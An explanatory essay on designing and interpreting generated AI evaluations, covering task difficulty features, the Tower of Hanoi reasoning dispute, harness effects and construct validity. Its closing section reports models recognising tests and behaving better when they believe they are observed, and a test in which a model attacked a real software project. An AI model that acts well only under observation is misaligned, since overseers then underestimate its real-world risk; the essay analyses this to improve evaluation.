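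When an incidental does affect difficulty, the cause is often a radical that the designer overlooked. One item in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* was harder than others from the same template, probably because it interleaved two series with different multipliers, 3 and 2, while the others used 2 for both. False keys that are closer to the start than the real one are another overlooked radical.

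A feature can be incidental for most systems but a radical for one. Burnell and colleagues expected the side of the arena where the reward lay to be irrelevant in the Animal-AI tasks. Across 68 agents, its correlation with success was only 0.02, compared with −0.20 for distance. But one agent, Sparklemotion, did much better when the reward was on one side than when it was on the other.

### When a harder level measures something else

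A radical should make a task harder without changing which ability the task requires. Jahn and colleagues tested this by checking how closely the differences between people at the easy level matched those at the harder levels. Ability at the easy level shared about 91% of its variation with ability at the middle level, but only about 52–56% with ability at the hardest level, where people also had to keep track of which way a figure was turned. Many of the people who did best at the hardest level were probably good at something the easy items hardly required.

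Nobody would notice such a change from the average scores, which fell smoothly from level to level. An evaluator who raises k from 1 to 12 in the key-and-door class therefore can't assume the test still measures whether the agent can order steps. With twelve doors, it may mainly measure whether the agent can keep track of its position over hundreds of moves.

### Apple's puzzles of rising size

The best-known dispute over a generated test concerns this problem. In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size is set by one number. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest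 solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Ordinary language models matched or outperformed the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to almost zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

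Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the design of the test had caused most of the failures. One objection was that long solutions exceeded the limit of 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models write. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves and would need about 330,000 tokens, at about 10 tokens per move. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

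The length limit can't explain the failures on smaller towers. The models were already failing at eight disks, which take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit, and cites an output in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Lawsen also points out that small errors add up. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it writes T tokens without a mistake with probability

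$$P = p^T$$

With p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000, P is 37%. A model could therefore reason equally well at every puzzle size and still seem to collapse on the long ones.

Apple's data don't fit this explanation well. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A model that averages one error in 40 moves would solve the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, a little under half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Its error rate per move must therefore have risen as the tower grew.

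In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues excluded towers of more than 12 disks and answered their critics. They noted that the models failed well within the length limit. They also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's output, and its accuracy still collapsed.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from where it had left off. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks on. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

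So the failures on the Tower of Hanoi were real, at least for models of that generation working without tools, but it is less clear which ability the models lacked. Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method into the prompt, and the models did no better. The models Lawsen tested could write a program that contains the method. These results suggest that the models knew how to solve the puzzle but couldn't write out hundreds of steps without making a mistake. The test measured accurate execution, which is worth measuring, but it is poor evidence about whether a model can work out a solution.

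### Tools and the harness

If accurate execution is the weak point, a model that can run code should do much better. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested this. Models had to predict the next step in problems of increasing depth, where a guess would be right once in 220 times. Without tools, the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model had collapsed by depth 31. When the model could run code, it was nearly perfect even at greater depths. Two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6, also stayed accurate at large depths with tools and became less accurate without them.

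Shojaee and colleagues reject the use of tools in their test. They compare it to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the students understand. Excluding tools is fair if the claim is about what a model can do unaided, but wrong if it is about the systems people use, which can usually run code. The evaluator therefore has to decide which claim the test is meant to support before deciding whether to allow tools.

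The harness can matter as much as the task, even when nobody adds a tool. In the trials for *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when the harness asked for one action per turn. They succeeded 20 times when they planned several steps per turn, and 11 times when they had to write out the whole route at once. Replacing "turn left" and "turn right" with compass directions cut successes from 27 to 12. An evaluator who used only the whole-route version would have badly underestimated how well these models navigate a maze.

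This doesn't always happen. In the Hanoi experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when asked for only a few moves at a time. Evaluators can only find out by trying more than one harness. When scores differ as widely as GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, evaluators should report both.

### One procedure for a whole class

The river-crossing puzzle in Apple's test has a different weakness. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues varied the number of pairs and the size of the boat. With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across. With a boat for three, it had the most trouble with four and five pairs.

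A boat for four makes the puzzle trivial, even with a hundred pairs instead of five. One pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. A model that finds this routine only has to repeat two steps. The boat for three allows no such routine, and few sequences of crossings work. Difficulty therefore depends much less on the number of pairs, which was supposed to be the radical, than on whether a simple routine exists.

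Familiarity can make a class easier for a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move river-crossing puzzle with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few of the larger river-crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web. For this reason, they warn against comparing difficulty between puzzles. Success on a famous puzzle may likewise reflect familiarity rather than a general ability.

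Research on people suggests how far practice can raise a test score without raising the underlying ability. According to Sommer and Arendasy, practising sample items raises scores by 0.22 to 0.40 standard deviations, and coaching by 0.33 to 0.64. These gains don't extend beyond the kind of item practised to broader abilities such as general reasoning. People who retake a test also improve, usually by about 0.4 standard deviations on the same items and about 0.2 on a different version. But if the new version differs only in its surface features, the gain is often almost as large as on the same items.

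This is a problem for evaluators who rely on fresh seeds, because a fresh seed changes surface features. Language models differ from people in many ways, so the effects may not be the same size. But the explanation Sommer and Arendasy favour, that practice teaches test-takers which strategy works on which kind of item, could apply to both. For example, a strategy for fetching keys works on every seed.

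### Impossible and badly scored instances

Apple's original river-crossing test also included puzzles with no solution. The boat held three people in all the larger puzzles, which is too few to get six or more pairs across. Lawsen pointed out that the models received zero for not solving these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues later removed them, but maintain that their conclusion stands because the models were already failing with three pairs.

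Faults of this kind are especially misleading when they become more common as tasks get larger. Suppose that 2% of a generator's smallest instances and 40% of its largest are impossible. A perfect agent's success rate would fall from 98% to 60%, and the drop would look like a limit of the agent's ability.

The best figures for how often generators go wrong come from tests for people. Researchers using the common design method that Sommer and Arendasy describe often had to discard 10–30% of their generated items after trying them out. Some items didn't fit the statistical model, and others were harder for one group of people than for another of equal ability, so a discarded item wasn't necessarily broken. Researchers discarded 1% or less with the stricter method, in which designers list features that would bring in irrelevant skills and stop the generator from using them.

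A more basic fault of items written by language models is that they often have more than one correct answer, even when the prompts are elaborate. Sommer and Arendasy add that human writers sometimes make the same mistake when an item is too hard for them. Human review is therefore weakest for the hardest tasks, which evaluators of strong AI systems need most.

A program can replace much of this review when it can search every possible course of action. The MultiNet team used such a search, capped at 500,000 states, to confirm that each maze has a solution. They also checked that each mechanism in a chain stays out of reach until the agent has operated the one before it, and that no single distractor can make a maze unsolvable. Because of the last check, an agent that wastes time on a wrong key can always recover, so any failure to recover is due to the agent. This kind of search isn't feasible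 for richer tasks, such as repairing a large program.

Even a solvable task can give misleading results if its instructions and scoring don't match. In Blocks World, another of Apple's puzzles, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Apple instructed models to use the fewest moves possible, but its simulator accepted any correct solution. Lawsen notes that a good solution is quick to find, but that finding the shortest one is known to be hard. A model that followed the instructions may therefore have been working on a harder problem than the one Apple scored.

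### What abstract tasks leave out

Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and leave out most of the knowledge that real problems require. Their method also depends on a simulator that can judge every step, and many kinds of work can't be checked this way. If a manager asks an agent to "sort out the billing problem", the agent has to find out which problem the manager means, which customers it affects and what would count as solving it. It may also have to notice that it should ask before issuing refunds. Tasks in the key-and-door class require none of these steps at any values of n, k and d.

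The MultiNet researchers point out a weakness of realistic tests. A model has usually seen online shops and file managers in its training data, so if it succeeds in one, an evaluator can't tell whether it learned how the interface works or remembered it. The researchers used mazes instead, giving up realism to control what the models could already know. The mazes are only a stand-in for unfamiliar software, though, and the experiments don't test how good a stand-in they are.

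An evaluator can keep some realism and some control by starting from realistic material and changing one feature. The MultiNet paper cites a study of models that find the right button or menu on a screen. The models scored over 85% on standard benchmarks but lost 27 to 56 percentage points when the instructions required spatial reasoning, such as finding a button by its position relative to another. The screens remained realistic, and the controlled change revealed a weakness that the standard scores did not show.

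Ambiguity is harder to generate because the generator needs to know the right answer. The generator can give a simulated customer a definite wish and leave part of it out of the instructions, so that the agent can succeed only by asking. The evaluator can then vary how much is missing and check whether agents ask more often when more is left out. This method doesn't cover real customers who sometimes don't know what they want until they see it.

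### Does the score predict anything outside the class?

Bieger and colleagues hoped that a learner's average results over a class would predict how much training it needs for a new task with broadly similar properties, provided that scores on different tasks are on the same scale and the evaluator corrects for each task's size and complexity. A successful prediction would support a claim about tasks like those in the class, but showing general ability requires successful predictions for tasks unlike them.

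Even within a class, the way an evaluator scores the results can change which system looks better. Liu and colleagues compared four models on both the tasks and the quiz in their text-based worlds:

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75% | 50.23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.84% | 54.25% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.16% | 52.41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.38% | 58.55% |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest quiz score, and the model that completed the fewest had the highest. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to how well an agent understands its environment.

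The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it covers only four models and they didn't all face the same quiz. If an agent never had the chance to see something, the correct response to a question about it is that the question can't be answered from what the agent saw. Qwen3-32B completed half as many tasks as GPT-5.1 and may have seen less, so its score may partly reflect how often it rightly gave that response. Still, an evaluator claiming that one of these models "understands its surroundings" would have to say which score supports the claim.

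The direct way to test a wider claim is to give the same systems a generated test and a set of realistic tasks, and correlate the scores. With only five systems, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.99, so it is compatible with no relationship. With 20 systems, the interval is about 0.55 to 0.92. Running more seeds makes each system's score more precise but doesn't increase the sample size for the correlation, which is the number of systems.

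A high correlation could also arise for an uninteresting reason. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so almost any two tests will agree to some extent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) therefore asks for discriminating power as well as agreement. The simplest model that expresses both is the latent factor model, in which a system's score on a test is

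$$x = \lambda\theta + s + e$$

Here θ is the system's level of the underlying ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, s is whatever is specific to the test, and e is measurement error. Two planning tests should share a θ that a vocabulary test does not depend on.

To check for this, an evaluator can hold general ability constant. Let r be the correlation between the generated test and the realistic tasks, and suppose that each of them correlates at g with a broad index of model ability. The correlation that remains among systems with the same index is

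$$r' = \frac{r - g^2}{1 - g^2}$$

If r is 0.80 and g is 0.85, r′ is only 0.28. The generated test would look like a strong predictor of realistic work, but a user who already knew the broad index would learn little more from it.

When Prime Intellect trained a model on generated tasks, its scores on outside tests rose, which showed that practice carried over to other tasks. The result doesn't show that the highest-scoring of several models on the generated tasks would also do best elsewhere. A model could score highly because its developer had trained it on the generator for longer, and such training could weaken the correlation with performance elsewhere that made the test useful.

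### When the system recognises a test

Some tests measure how a system behaves rather than how able it is, for example whether an agent would break a rule to reach its goal. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes what a model can do from what it will do. An artificial setting is more of a problem for tests of what a model will do. An agent still has to find its way out of a maze that it recognises as a test, but if it recognises a temptation as a test, it can behave well until the test is over.

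Models have become better at recognising tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better at this than earlier models, which made it hard for researchers to tell whether it had good values or only behaved well when observed. Claude Mythos Preview seems to recognise tests even more often than Claude Opus 4.6. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, analyses a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. In that analysis, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test rather than from better behaviour.

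Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 1% when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of the generated scenarios as tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 2.8%, while the rate in real use will be closer to 10%. Testing more instances would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The risk is particularly high with generated scenarios, because instances from one generator tend to share the same invented company names, tidy files and easy opportunities to break the rules.

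An evaluator can vary how artificial the environment looks. For example, a model could face the same temptation to break a rule in an obviously artificial office and in one containing copies of real documents, with the same possible gain and chance of discovery. If the model breaks the rule more often in the realistic version, the artificial one underestimates the risk. If the rates are equal, the setting may not matter, or the model may have recognised both as tests.
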